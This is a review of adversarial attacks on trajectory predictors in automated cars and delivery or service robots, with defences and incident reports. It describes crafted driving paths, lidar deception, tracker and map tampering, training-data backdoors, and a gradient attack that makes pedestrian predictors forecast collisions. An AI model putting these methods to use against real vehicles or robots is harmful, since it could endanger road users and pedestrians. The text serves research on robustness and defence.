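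In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), models that learned to drive through real intersections were about equally accurate on ordinary data but differed in sensitivity to attacks. None of these experiments included QCNet, DeMo, DONUT or MoCAR, the leading research models on Argoverse 2. The *STEP* experiments and DTP-Attack mislead one forecast at a time, so they do not show whether a newer predictor would recover over the next few seconds.

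Maps improve robustness most consistently. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its error under attack by 31%. Adding a map also reduced the success rate of DTP-Attack on nuScenes from 78% to 41%, which is still high. Most recent predictors use maps, so they are probably somewhat harder to mislead through a vehicle's movements.

### Sensors, tracking, maps and training data

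An attacker can also mislead the predictor by interfering with the automated car's sensor measurements instead of driving in a particular way. The car's software can then place a real vehicle slightly wrong or detect one that is not there. Lou and colleagues presented an attack on trajectory prediction that works by deceiving lidar at the 2024 USENIX Security conference.

An attacker can also mislead a predictor through the tracker. A tracker normally compensates for brief detection errors, but if it links a vehicle to the wrong measurement, it can estimate a speed and direction the vehicle never had. Zhang and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues (2020), who attacked multi-object tracking.

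The physical limits of a real car matter less here, because no car has to drive the path. The predictor may receive a physically impossible history, so the attacks that moved positions freely are more relevant here than to crafted driving, where they exaggerate the danger. The tracker still provides some protection, because most trackers assume that objects move smoothly and tend to reject or smooth out sudden jumps. An attack that works on the predictor alone may therefore fail in a complete car.

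Altering the map could make a predictor expect other vehicles to follow a lane that does not exist. This would work best on predictors that rely heavily on the map, which also better resist driving crafted to mislead them. A predictor that largely ignores the road, as LaneGCN did in tests by Hallgarten and colleagues, would be hard to mislead this way. Many companies prepare and distribute their own maps, so an outsider would probably have to break into their systems or change the road itself.

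In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the predictor's training data. The aim may be to create a backdoor, where the predictor works normally until another vehicle makes a particular movement. Schumann and colleagues mention this as a separate line of research, which includes a 2024 study by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues. A backdoor could affect every car that runs the model, and ordinary accuracy tests could miss it because they are unlikely to include the triggering movement. But the attacker needs access to the training data, which is easier to get with a public dataset than with recordings that a company collects and checks itself.

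### Would anyone do this?

The first obstacle to an attack through crafted driving is getting access to the model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) points out that many studies assume white-box access, even though most driving systems are black boxes to outsiders. A thief, an employee or a skilled researcher who takes a car apart might obtain the model. Anyone else would have to use a substitute model, and the transfer results suggest that this often weakens the attack.

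The attacker must also drive precisely. If the crafted path differs from a normal one by 20 centimetres, a steering error of the same size could erase the difference. Zhang and colleagues assume no such error in their experiments. The automated car's measurement errors would further distort the path that the predictor receives. An attacker could search for a path that works despite these errors, but its effect would probably be smaller. The smooth paths of SA-Attack would be easier to drive, but the attacker would need the model's parameters to generate them.

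Even a capable attacker has simpler options. He can make an automated car brake by cutting in front of it or braking sharply himself, and he can make it expect a lane change by starting one. People obstructing robotaxis have not needed to understand the cars' predictors. In 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones, and in February 2024 a crowd in the city set fire to an empty Waymo car.

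Unlike these methods, crafted driving lets the attacker appear innocent. Someone staging a crash for insurance money could benefit if the recordings showed him staying in his lane while the automated car braked for no visible reason. He could also repeat the method on other cars with the same software. This motive is conceivable, but the attack requires technical skill that insurance fraud does not normally need, and the automated car would record his movements each time.

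Poisoned data and altered maps could affect a whole fleet, which might interest a hostile government or a saboteur inside the company. Someone with that much access could probably also tamper with the planner or the braking software, which would have a more direct effect. A backdoor in the predictor would mainly appeal to an attacker who wanted the fault to stay hidden for a long time.

No attack on a predictor in public traffic appears to have been confirmed. Zhang, Cao, Yin and Li, each with colleagues, all used recorded or simulated traffic. Of the systems they attacked, the closest to a production system was Baidu Apollo, the open driving software, which Zhang and colleagues misled in a simulator. An attack on the road could go unrecognised because the attacker might look like an unsteady driver in the targeted car's recordings.

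For the same reason, an unsteady driver might mislead a predictor by accident. Zhang and colleagues believe that adversarial paths can occur naturally with "reasonable probability", since a small share of ordinary drivers vary their speed in this way. They do not estimate how often such driving causes a large error, but judging by their data, strong acceleration alone is usually not enough. On Apolloscape, without any attack, the ADE was 31% higher in scenes with strong acceleration than in calmer ones, whereas the attack raised it by 239%.

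## What the planner does with a manipulated forecast

Zhang and colleagues tested whether planners act on manipulated forecasts. They worked out how hard a car would brake in response to one, then attacked a complete driving system in a simulator.

### The hard-brake case

In their main example, another car drives beside the ego vehicle and stays in its lane. Over three seconds of forecasts, the attacker moves this car at most 0.5 metres from its recorded path to make the predictor GRIP++ forecast a drift towards the ego vehicle. The average sideways error in the forecasts rises from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. In three successive forecasts, half a second apart, the other car's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's, as it would in a lane change.

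Under the planning logic in Baidu Apollo's open code, the car tries to stop short of the crossing point. The braking this takes is

deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance to the stopping point)

The required braking in this scene is 12 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s, for example, needs 12 m/s² to stop within 4.2 metres but only 6 m/s² to stop within 8.3 metres, so a small change in where the paths cross can greatly change the braking required. When Zhang and colleagues used a predictor trained to resist the attack, the sideways error fell by only 28%, to 0.91 metres, and the paths still crossed. But the required braking fell by half, to 6 m/s².

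No ordinary car can brake at 12 m/s², because its tyres allow about 10 m/s² at most. The 12 m/s² figure also exceeds the limit for normal driving in the software's settings. How hard a car would really brake depends on how its planner handles a demand the car cannot meet. Uber's software in Tempe, for instance, capped braking at 7 m/s².

The simulator test is better evidence that a complete system would react. Baidu Apollo 6.0 uses its own recurrent network to predict motion from two seconds of history, sampled at ten positions per second. In the LGSVL simulator, the attacker's path made this predictor forecast a lane change that did not happen, and the Apollo car braked. The test shows that a false forecast can make the car brake, but it covers only one scenario and doesn't report how hard the car braked, so it doesn't show that the braking would cause a crash.

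In another of their examples, a car about 10 metres ahead varies its speed slightly, and the forecast's backward error grows fourteenfold, from 0.22 to 2.99 metres. The planner slows down for braking that never happens. In a third example, the attacker moves into the ego vehicle's lane on a path that hides the manoeuvre. The error only doubles, from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, but the ego vehicle recognises the lane change 2.5 seconds late. At 15 m/s it would travel 37.5 metres in that time, twice the distance it needs to stop.

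### How often plans change

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested many more scenes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*. Their attacker places small objects around a parked car so that the ego vehicle's lidar software miscalculates the parked car's position, and Trajectron++ then predicts that the parked car will pull out. The forecast goes to a model predictive control (MPC) planner, which uses a model of the ego vehicle to calculate the best steering and speed for the next few seconds, carries out the first part of that plan and then calculates again.

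Across 100 nuScenes scenes at four speeds each, the researchers classed more than half of the 400 plans as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. Their thresholds are low. A plan counts as sudden braking or acceleration if it differs by more than 2 metres along the road from the plan without an attack. Changing the acceleration by a constant 0.44 m/s² for three seconds, which passengers would hardly notice, is enough to produce that difference.

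The paper also reports a "collision rate" of up to 63%. This is the share of forecasts in which the parked car's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's planned path, not a rate of actual crashes.

The researchers then drove a test car past a parked Tesla with two cardboard sheets on tripods beside it. They fed the recorded sensor data to the driving software afterwards, so the car never braked for the false forecast. In 18 of 20 passes, at 5 or 10 km/h, the software's plan shifted by more than a metre. Sheets in random positions never changed the plan that much, even when they produced a wrong forecast, because the Tesla's predicted path did not cross the test car's.

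### Two planners under attack

Cao and colleagues counted collisions when they used AdvDO, their attack with drivable paths, against two planners. The rule-based planner keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The MPC planner first generates a set of possible paths that follow the shape of the road, so it can move sideways around an obstacle.

In the open-loop tests, the car made one six-second plan and followed it to the end. In the closed-loop tests, it made a new plan every half-second, and the attacker tried to manipulate six forecasts in a row. The table gives the number of scenes out of 150.

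| Planner | Collisions, open loop | Collisions, closed loop | Left the road, open loop | Left the road, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | 12 | none | none |
| MPC | 10 | 7 | 43 | 23 |

The rule-based planner crashed more often because it could not steer around an oncoming car, but it never left the road. The MPC planner avoided more collisions but often drove off the road. A planner's design can therefore determine whether a car under attack hits another vehicle or leaves the road.

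Replanning reduced the harm for both planners. A car with a fixed plan follows one bad forecast for six seconds, whereas a replanning car can correct course half a second later. The closed-loop attack was also harder, since one path had to distort six forecasts. A car that doesn't respond to new information for six seconds would probably crash more often even without an attack, so not all of the improvement comes from recovering from manipulated forecasts.

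Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often the planners crashed without an attack, so we cannot tell how many of these collisions the attack caused. Even with perfect forecasts, a planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested caused collisions in 12% of their deliberately difficult scenes, compared with 8% and 5% for the two planners here in closed loop. The road departures are even harder to interpret. A false forecast can make a car swerve, but it does not change where the road edge is, so the MPC planner may have had trouble staying on the road even without the attack.

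The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In one example, the ego vehicle stopped because of a false forecast and another vehicle hit it from behind. A human driver might have braked in time, so the test probably produced more of these collisions than real traffic would.

Cao and colleagues also weighted the prediction errors by how much each agent affects the plan, using Ivanovic and Pavone's method. Under attack, the weighted error rose by 49% for the map-based versions of AgentFormer and Trajectron++, while the ordinary average displacement error (ADE) rose by 85% and 70%, respectively. Much of the added error was therefore on agents that mattered less to the planner. This is only partly reassuring, because the method gives too little weight to missed conflicts.

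### What makes an error worse, and what absorbs it

Speed makes a false conflict more dangerous because the braking needed to stop within a given distance grows with the square of the speed. A car that needs 6 m/s² to stop from 10 m/s would need 24 m/s² to stop in the same distance from 20 m/s, far more than its tyres allow. Forecast errors also tend to be larger in fast traffic because agents travel farther within the forecast horizon, and Cao and colleagues found higher miss rates in such traffic.

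The duration of the error matters too. Suppose a false forecast makes the ego vehicle brake at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s. A driver 15 metres behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, then brakes just as hard for just as long. The gap shrinks by the speed the ego vehicle loses multiplied by the driver's reaction time, so it shrinks more the longer the ego vehicle brakes.

| Duration of false forecast | Speed lost | Remaining gap |
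|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s | 10.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s | 6 m |
| 1.5 s | 9 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | Collision |

If the car replans after half a second with a correct forecast, the driver behind is startled but has plenty of room. The three false forecasts in the hard-brake case could keep the car braking for 1.5 seconds. At 6 m/s², the driver behind would narrowly avoid hitting the car, but at 9 m/s² she would hit it.

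Replanning helps less once the car has committed to a manoeuvre. If the car is already halfway into the next lane or has started to turn across oncoming traffic, a correct forecast may come too late for any safe option.

Considering several predicted paths also helps, though not against every attack. Zhang and colleagues used only the most probable path from Trajectron++, which makes it easier for an attack to change the plan. In tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the contingency planner crashed less often than the one that used a single path, but those tests involved ordinary prediction errors rather than attacks. If an attacker hides a real lane change, a planner with several branches can still prepare for it if one branch includes it. One attack by Schumann and colleagues tries to prevent this preparation by making the car disregard a possible collision until it is too late.

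A cautious planner may be easier to exploit with false conflicts. The planner in the earlier example brakes whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 3%, so an attacker only has to raise the probability of a false lane change above that level to make it brake. A planner that follows the most probable path reacts only if the false lane change becomes the most likely outcome.

Safety margins involve a similar trade-off. A longer following distance gives the car more time to respond to a conflict it detects late, but a larger required clearance makes the planner react to smaller false drifts. If two cars are 1.5 metres apart, a planner that requires 1 metre of clearance will react to a false drift of 0.5 metres, while one that requires 0.5 metres will tolerate a drift of up to 1 metre.

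### Do end-to-end models remove the weakness?

An end-to-end driving model may have no separate predictor to attack, but Jeon and colleagues found that its plans can still depend on internal predictions. *Challenger*, a 2025 project that generates videos of difficult traffic, describes prediction errors by the end-to-end model UniAD. In one scene, a car in the right-hand lane is about to overtake. UniAD predicts that the car will turn right, probably because most cars in that lane did so in its training data, and fails to yield. In another, UniAD predicts that a car will go straight and does not respond when the car cuts in.

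End-to-end training did not remove the weakness in these cases. UniAD still produces forecasts of other vehicles' motion, so the researchers could see the errors in them. The same errors would be harder to spot in a network without explicit forecasts.

Unlike *Challenger*, *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets the ego vehicle's actions affect the scene. It tested UniAD and another end-to-end model, VAD, in closed loop on 500 recorded traffic segments. Each model first drove among vehicles that replayed their recorded paths. A predictor then proposed 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle, and the researchers chose a plausible, smooth one that would hit the ego vehicle early. On the second run, with that vehicle following the chosen path, UniAD completed 40% of the segments, down from 87%, and VAD completed 41%, down from 81%.

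These results show that the models cope badly with aggressive traffic, but they are weaker evidence about misleading forecasts. The other vehicle actually cuts in or brakes, so a model could predict its movement correctly and still have too little time to avoid it. The researchers did not test human drivers or a modular system in the same situations. The models also drove on computer-generated camera images, on which UniAD's object detection score was about half its score on real images. This handicap affected both runs but may have mattered more when another car came close.

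Other studies attack the camera images themselves. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested the models Transfuser and Interfuser on one busy 1.1-kilometre route in the CARLA simulator. The attacks blurred the images, added coloured stripes or inserted false objects, and left the other sensors alone. The driving score fell by up to 99%, and even intermittent interference could cause severe failures. A 99% fall does not necessarily mean many crashes, because the score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations, and a car that stops and never moves again can also score close to zero.

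*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that very small image changes can also cause sudden acceleration or wrong steering. This weakness differs from the one in the hard-brake case because an attacker cannot alter individual pixels in this way through crafted driving.

Newer models that reason in words before choosing a path are also vulnerable. In closed-loop tests in *ReasonBreak* (2026), attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases against Alpamayo1 and 48% against its successor, Alpamayo1.5. The paper analyses the effects on safety separately, so a successful attack did not necessarily cause a crash. In runs that were already unsafe without an attack, the attacks tended to make the car leave its lane or the road sooner.

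These studies show that end-to-end models can be attacked. None of them compares an end-to-end model with a modular system facing the same crafted path, so they don't show which is easier to mislead through another car's movements.

The May 2026 intersection study, *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three models live on an Audi Q8. The models predicted the car's own path from 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and up to ten nearby road users. When the researchers altered these numbers digitally, the final displacement error rose from less than 0.1 metres to as much as 8 metres. The study did not test a planner, and the car never followed the predicted paths, so the experiment measured neither collisions nor the effect of replanning.

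The attack could also change inputs that no other driver controls, such as the ego vehicle's measured speed and the shape of the lane. It could change each input value by up to 0.05, whatever the unit. That is 5 centimetres for a position in metres, but for lane curvature, if measured in the usual unit of 1/metre, it is enough to make a straight road look like a bend with a 20-metre radius. A path that is 8 metres off may then be a reasonable response to a road that looks very different, rather than a sign that the model overreacts to tiny changes.

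## Mobile robots among pedestrians

Delivery robots, warehouse vehicles, service robots and humanoids share space with people on foot and mostly move at walking pace. A 1.5-tonne car at 54 km/h has nearly 1,400 times the kinetic energy of a 50-kilogram delivery robot at 8 km/h. A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at a gentle 1 m/s² stops within half a metre.

People pass much closer to a robot than to a moving car, so a forecast error of 30 centimetres can cause a collision. Pedestrians have no lanes to follow, and they react to the robot by stepping aside, stopping to film it or blocking it for fun, so the robot's own movement changes what it has to predict. *Winding Through* (2021) notes that these reactions are poorly understood and depend partly on how new the robot is to people. According to *A Study in Zucker* (2023), many predictors that do well on recorded crowds and traffic have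 never been tested on people interacting with a robot.

A robot that cannot find a safe path usually stops. At walking pace this is often the right choice, but it depends on where the robot is. In January 2026, a train hit a Coco delivery robot that had stopped on a railway line in Miami, according to ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’*. A robot that stops on a crossing blocks turning cars, and one that stops in a doorway may block an exit. A warehouse vehicle that brakes suddenly can drop its load. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its posture and feet to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall on someone. A two-wheeled balancing robot must roll its wheels further forward to tilt its body back before it can slow down. The experiments and incidents below involve delivery robots and research robots, so they apply to warehouse vehicles and humanoids only by analogy.

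### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described a failure they called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, even though a usable path normally exists.

One cause is that forecasts become less certain further into the future. Suppose a robot predicts that a person will walk straight down a corridor 3 metres wide, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in the person's sideways speed. The band with a 95% probability of containing the person is about 1.2 metres wide after one second and 3.5 metres wide after three, which is wider than the corridor, and each additional person adds another band.

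In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that making forecasts more precise, for example with better models of walking or with prediction regions that stay small, works only in sparse crowds. He considers a planner that knows everyone's future path exactly and assigns each robot path a penalty for distance and collisions. Each extra person only reduces the free space, so the penalty for even the best path rises without limit as the crowd grows. Uncertainty can only raise it further. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, such a planner sends it around the whole group, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not anticipate cooperation hit a wall while trying to make way.

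The argument assumes that people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does. A truly perfect forecast would include how people respond to each path the robot might take. Trautman and Krause's claim that prediction has "little to do" with freezing therefore applies to forecasts that treat each person separately, and their own remedy is a different kind of prediction.

### Predicting the robot and people together

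People get through crowds by making room for one another. Trautman's method, called interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate probability distribution over each path, then multiplies them together with a term ψ that makes close encounters unlikely:

p(all paths | observations) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

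ψ = product, over every pair and every time step, of [1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)]

Z makes the probabilities sum to one, d is the distance between the pair, h sets the safety margin, and α sets the strength of the repulsion. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at distance h, and 0.99 at distance 3h. Combinations in which two paths meet become very improbable, and in the remaining combinations the paths bend around one another. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination, then repeats the calculation as new observations arrive.

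The term ψ makes a collision equally improbable whether the robot or the person gives way, so the robot may rely on the person to do part of the avoiding. Suppose a robot and a person, each 0.5 metres wide, approach head-on and need 0.8 metres between their centres to pass comfortably. The joint forecast has each of them move 0.4 metres aside. If the person is looking at a phone and does not move, their centres are only 0.4 metres apart when they meet, and they collide.

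Trautman rejects a more extreme version in which everyone gives way to any path the robot chooses, because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. He also argues that his own method corrects itself, because as the robot nears someone who keeps walking straight, the observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around. He saw this in his experiments. But a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s close a 2-metre gap in about 0.8 seconds, so the correction has to come early. Someone who starts to step aside and then steps back could delay it.

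Trautman tested the method in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of his method, which also modelled where people might be heading. That version performed about as well as human remote operators at densities near one person per square metre. A widely used reactive method was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

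These results are unusually extensive for a physical robot, but Trautman tracked the diners with overhead cameras, and a robot that relies on its own sensors can lose sight of people hidden behind others. *Frozone* (2020) makes a similar objection to several early remedies, which their developers validated with fixed cameras or in simulation.

### An attack on pedestrian predictors

Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tested whether predictors had learned that people avoid each other. They searched for small changes to one person's observed positions that made the predictor forecast a collision between that person and someone else. They counted a collision when two predicted positions came within 20 centimetres of each other at the same moment, close enough that real bodies would overlap.

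The attack first runs the predictor and measures the distance between the chosen person and every neighbour at every future time step. It then uses the gradient to change the chosen person's history to shrink these distances. Each coordinate may change by at most 20 centimetres, and the search stops at the first predicted collision or after 100 rounds.

Shrinking all the distances at once works poorly, because much of the effort goes into people who are far away. Saadatnejad and colleagues therefore gave each combination of neighbour and time step a weight:

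minimise: sum of (weight × tanh(distance)) + 0.1 × size of the change − 0.5 × concentration of the weights

The weights sum to one, and the search adjusts them together with the history. They start equal and gradually concentrate on the person and moment where a collision is easiest to produce. The tanh function levels off at large distances, which reduces the influence of distant people.

The attack worked on all six predictors. Most of the data came from pedestrian recordings, including ETH/UCY. The predictors used eight or nine past positions to predict twelve future ones.

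| Predictor | Predicted collisions, no attack | Predicted collisions, attack | Average change to each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise that moved D-Pool's input positions by an average of 20 centimetres produced predicted collisions in 17.6% of cases, while adversarially chosen changes about a fifth as large produced them in 88%. The predictors also relied too heavily on the last observed position, which helps to explain why moving positions by a few centimetres is enough to produce a predicted collision. With positions 0.4 seconds apart, moving the last one by 4 centimetres shifts the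 end of a 4.8-second constant-velocity forecast by about half a metre.

Changes designed to mislead one model often misled another. Among the four models that shared the same data, these transferred attacks caused collisions in 41% to 88% of cases. They caused collisions in at most 1.3% of cases for the social force model, an older method with a hand-written rule that people repel each other, but that model is less accurate on ordinary data.

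This test largely avoids the objection that the altered history might point to a different future. People rarely walk into each other, so a predicted collision is almost certainly wrong whichever way they are heading. But even without an attack, the models predicted collisions in 7% to 16% of cases, so they had not reliably learned that people avoid collisions.

No pedestrian could deliberately place each step to within 3 centimetres, and the attack's search did not require smooth movement. When Saadatnejad and colleagues smoothed the altered histories before giving them to D-Pool, the collision rate fell from 88% to 62%. It rose to 72% when they designed the attack to account for the smoothing. Camera-based systems misplace people by more than 20 centimetres on average, so errors of the necessary size are common, but they would rarely form the worst pattern by chance.

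The experiment included no robot or planner, so the collision rate alone does not show how a predicted collision between two people would affect a robot. The prediction might not change the robot's path, or it might make the robot treat occupied space as free.

Work with Social-GAN, one of the attacked models, suggests that the effect could be smaller than the table implies. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) used it to guide a balancing robot among people in a laboratory. Its predictions stayed accurate in the real encounters, but the robot was no safer or more efficient than with a constant-velocity forecast. A planner that works equally well with a crude forecast can probably tolerate ordinary errors, but it may still react badly to errors an attacker has chosen, which Poddar and colleagues did not test.

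### Robots and uncooperative people

Several physical experiments since 2025 have included people who did not make way. In *NavG* (2025), a robot planned to pass behind a pedestrian in a lobby, but she deliberately stopped. The robot found too little space, partly because of perception errors, so it halted and tried to reverse. In a corridor, it steered around a woman who suddenly stepped into its path. In *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026), a robot travelled about 6 metres among six uncooperative walking pedestrians and reached its goal without colliding or freezing.

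These demonstrations show that a robot can cope with some uncooperative people, but they involve too few encounters to estimate how often it would fail. *Following Is All You Need* (2025) reports a longer run, with more than 40 encounters along a crowded 150-metre university corridor. The robot, limited to 1 m/s, followed people heading in its direction and switched to someone else if they slowed down. Following people lets the robot use gaps they have already made. However, the people it met were ordinary passers-by who could react to it, so the run did not test deliberate obstruction.

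Researchers can simulate pedestrians who never cooperate with the robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) used 20 simulated people who ignored the robot, so that it could not learn to push through and rely on them to move. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) also trained its robot to dodge people instead of expecting them to step aside. This training makes a robot less dependent on cooperation, but a robot that never expects anyone to move may again find no path through a dense crowd. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) instead predicts which pedestrians will cooperate.

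A test can also hide this dependence. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the simulated people could not see the robot during training but could during testing, so they did some of the avoiding in the test. *PopNavShift* (2026) offers a way to separate their contribution from the robot's. It replays the same 312 encounters with eight populations of simulated pedestrians and three robot controllers, keeping the starting positions and available space the same.

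Robots can perform poorly around uncooperative pedestrians for reasons other than faulty motion prediction. In the simulations of *SidewalkBench* (2026), camera-based navigation models succeeded in an average of only 17.3% of runs when an uncooperative pedestrian approached from the front and 19.4% when one approached from the side. But many of the models also had trouble getting past people who were standing still. The models' average success rate was only 30.6% when a single motionless person stood in the way and 12.2% when they met a queue.

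None of these experiments used a person walking a path calculated to mislead the predictor. Someone who wants to obstruct a robot has easier methods. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a well-placed obstacle in a tunnel forced a robot onto another route and delayed it by 10 seconds on average, without affecting its predictions of how people would move.

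### Injuries and collisions involving delivery robots

The incident with the most reported injuries happened in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. According to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, a delivery robot entered a crossing on a red light and a city bus braked sharply before hitting it. Standing passengers fell and up to nine were hurt, so even a slow, light robot can cause injuries to people it doesn't touch.

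The robot's developer, Starship, attributes the mistake mainly to the traffic signal. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, a Starship executive says that darkness and a lit billboard may have confused the system, and that a light sensor was not working properly. This is a perception failure. He also says that the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching it. A bus then hit the robot, so the software may have failed to detect the bus or misjudged where it would go, but the company's explanation does not establish whether either happened.

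An earlier collision in Tallinn looks more like a prediction error. On 22 April 2020, a robot was waiting on the pavement while a bus turned right in front of it. The driver told Rus.Postimees, in *Невозможное возможно?*, that about a third of the bus had passed the corner when the robot set off and hit the side of the bus. Nobody was hurt. The robot may have failed to predict that the rest of the bus would follow, or it may have failed to detect the bus's long side.

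A 32-year-old cyclist says that an Avride robot suddenly cut in front of him in Jersey City on 22 October 2025 and that he suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절* (Lee, 2026) reports that Avride confirmed an incident but declined to discuss details because of legal proceedings. The robot could have misjudged how soon the cyclist would arrive, or not detected him. Avride says on its website that ultrasonic sensors stop the robot immediately when something unexpected appears, but a cyclist can still hit a robot that has stopped in front of him.

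A lawsuit described in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* alleges that a Starship robot crossed in front of a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in September 2023, then backed into her as she walked behind it. A police report says that it reversed into her again while she was on the ground, according to World Journal's *遭送餐機器人撞傷 亞利桑納州婦人提告*. Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene* reports that Starship disputes liability and argues that she contributed to her injuries. The lawsuit also alleges that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards. If the operator was steering, a wrong prediction of her movement may have played no part.

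Robots from Serve and Coco each smashed into a glass bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026. A shelter does not move, so motion prediction was clearly not the problem. Coco said this was its first collision with a structure in more than a million miles, according to Asia Business Daily's *버스정류장 들이받고 '와장창'*. The report does not explain why the robot on the Miami railway line stopped. It could have frozen because of its forecasts, broken down or lost its connection.

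### Weaker evidence than for cars

None of these robot incidents can be traced firmly to a wrong prediction. For cars, recall reports and an NTSB investigation describe what the software predicted in several crashes, although most of those accounts come from the manufacturers. Accounts of the robot incidents come from press reports, lawsuits and brief company statements. The Machine Record's account of the 2026 Tallinn crash, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, lists no regulator's report or court document. So little has been published about causes that the lack of confirmed prediction failures is only weak evidence that such failures are rare.

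There is also no reliable injury rate. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), Starship says its robots have made 11 million deliveries and travelled 24 million kilometres. The company also says they had crossed the Tallinn junction more than 4,000 times without trouble. To calculate a rate from such distances, researchers would need a complete count of injuries, including those of people who fell while avoiding a robot.

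Experiments have also tested cars more fully than robots. In tests of forecasts alone, pedestrian predictors are at least as easy to mislead as vehicle predictors, and the changes needed are often smaller. For vehicles, researchers have gone further, misleading a complete driving system in a simulator and counting collisions while a car replanned. Saadatnejad and colleagues tested only the pedestrian forecasts. A comparable robot experiment would give the manipulated forecasts to the robot's planner, count contacts, falls and unsafe stops, and repeat the same encounters without the attack.

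## Making the predictor itself harder to mislead

Developers can try to make a predictor less fragile by changing its training, cleaning the histories it receives or combining many forecasts into one. Most of these defences are supported by experiments in which known attacks did less damage. A few come with a mathematical proof that no change to the input up to a stated size can move the forecast beyond a stated limit, a guarantee researchers call certified robustness.

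### Augmentation, smoothing and detection

Zhang and colleagues tested defences that exploit a typical feature of their adversarial paths, the frequent switching between speeding up and slowing down.

Data augmentation adds altered examples to the training data. The researchers shifted randomly chosen training histories by random amounts, within the limits they set for the attacker, so that the predictor would learn to handle irregular movement. Trajectory smoothing replaces each position with a weighted average of it and its neighbours, which evens out sudden changes. A predictor trained on unsmoothed histories may do badly on smoothed ones, so in one version the researchers also smoothed the training data.

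In another version, the system smooths only the histories that a detector flags as suspicious. One detector was a classifier that learned from the size and direction of the acceleration. The other, which worked better, was a rule that flags a history if its acceleration varies by more than a set amount. The table gives average changes in error on Apolloscape for three predictors.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error without attack |
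|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, plus smoothing in training and use | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing all histories, in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing flagged histories, in use only | −12% | +6% |

The best defence depended on the predictor. Augmentation alone reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, probably because its complex network had fitted the training data too closely. Smoothing helped FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions. The attack had multiplied the ADE on this dataset by about 3.4, and the best combination's 26% reduction would bring that down to about 2.5, leaving most of the added error in place.

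The detector caught 88% of adversarial paths and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. With 20 vehicles nearby, it would flag about five at any moment even with no attack. If one path in 10,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be real. These false alarms do little harm when the system only smooths the flagged history, but they would rule out a response such as emergency braking. The detector would probably miss more of the smooth paths that SA-Attack produces, since those paths need only gentle acceleration.

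### Training on attacks

Adversarial training uses the most harmful changes the developer can find instead of random ones. With θ for the predictor's parameters, the aim is to

minimise over θ: average over training scenes of [maximum over δ in Δ(ε) of error(g(H + δ), Y)]

In each round of training, an attack searches for the change δ that most increases the current predictor's error in each scene, and the training algorithm then adjusts θ to reduce the error on those altered histories. Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because it takes a lot of computation and because resistance to one attack goal may not extend to others.

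*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, by Cao and others from the AdvDO team, describes three obstacles and presents RobustTraj, a method for overcoming them. The first obstacle is that predictors such as AgentFormer use random numbers to generate different futures. This randomness disrupts the gradient that guides the search for attacks, so the search finds weak attacks and the predictor learns little from training on them. RobustTraj fixes the random input at its most likely value during the search.

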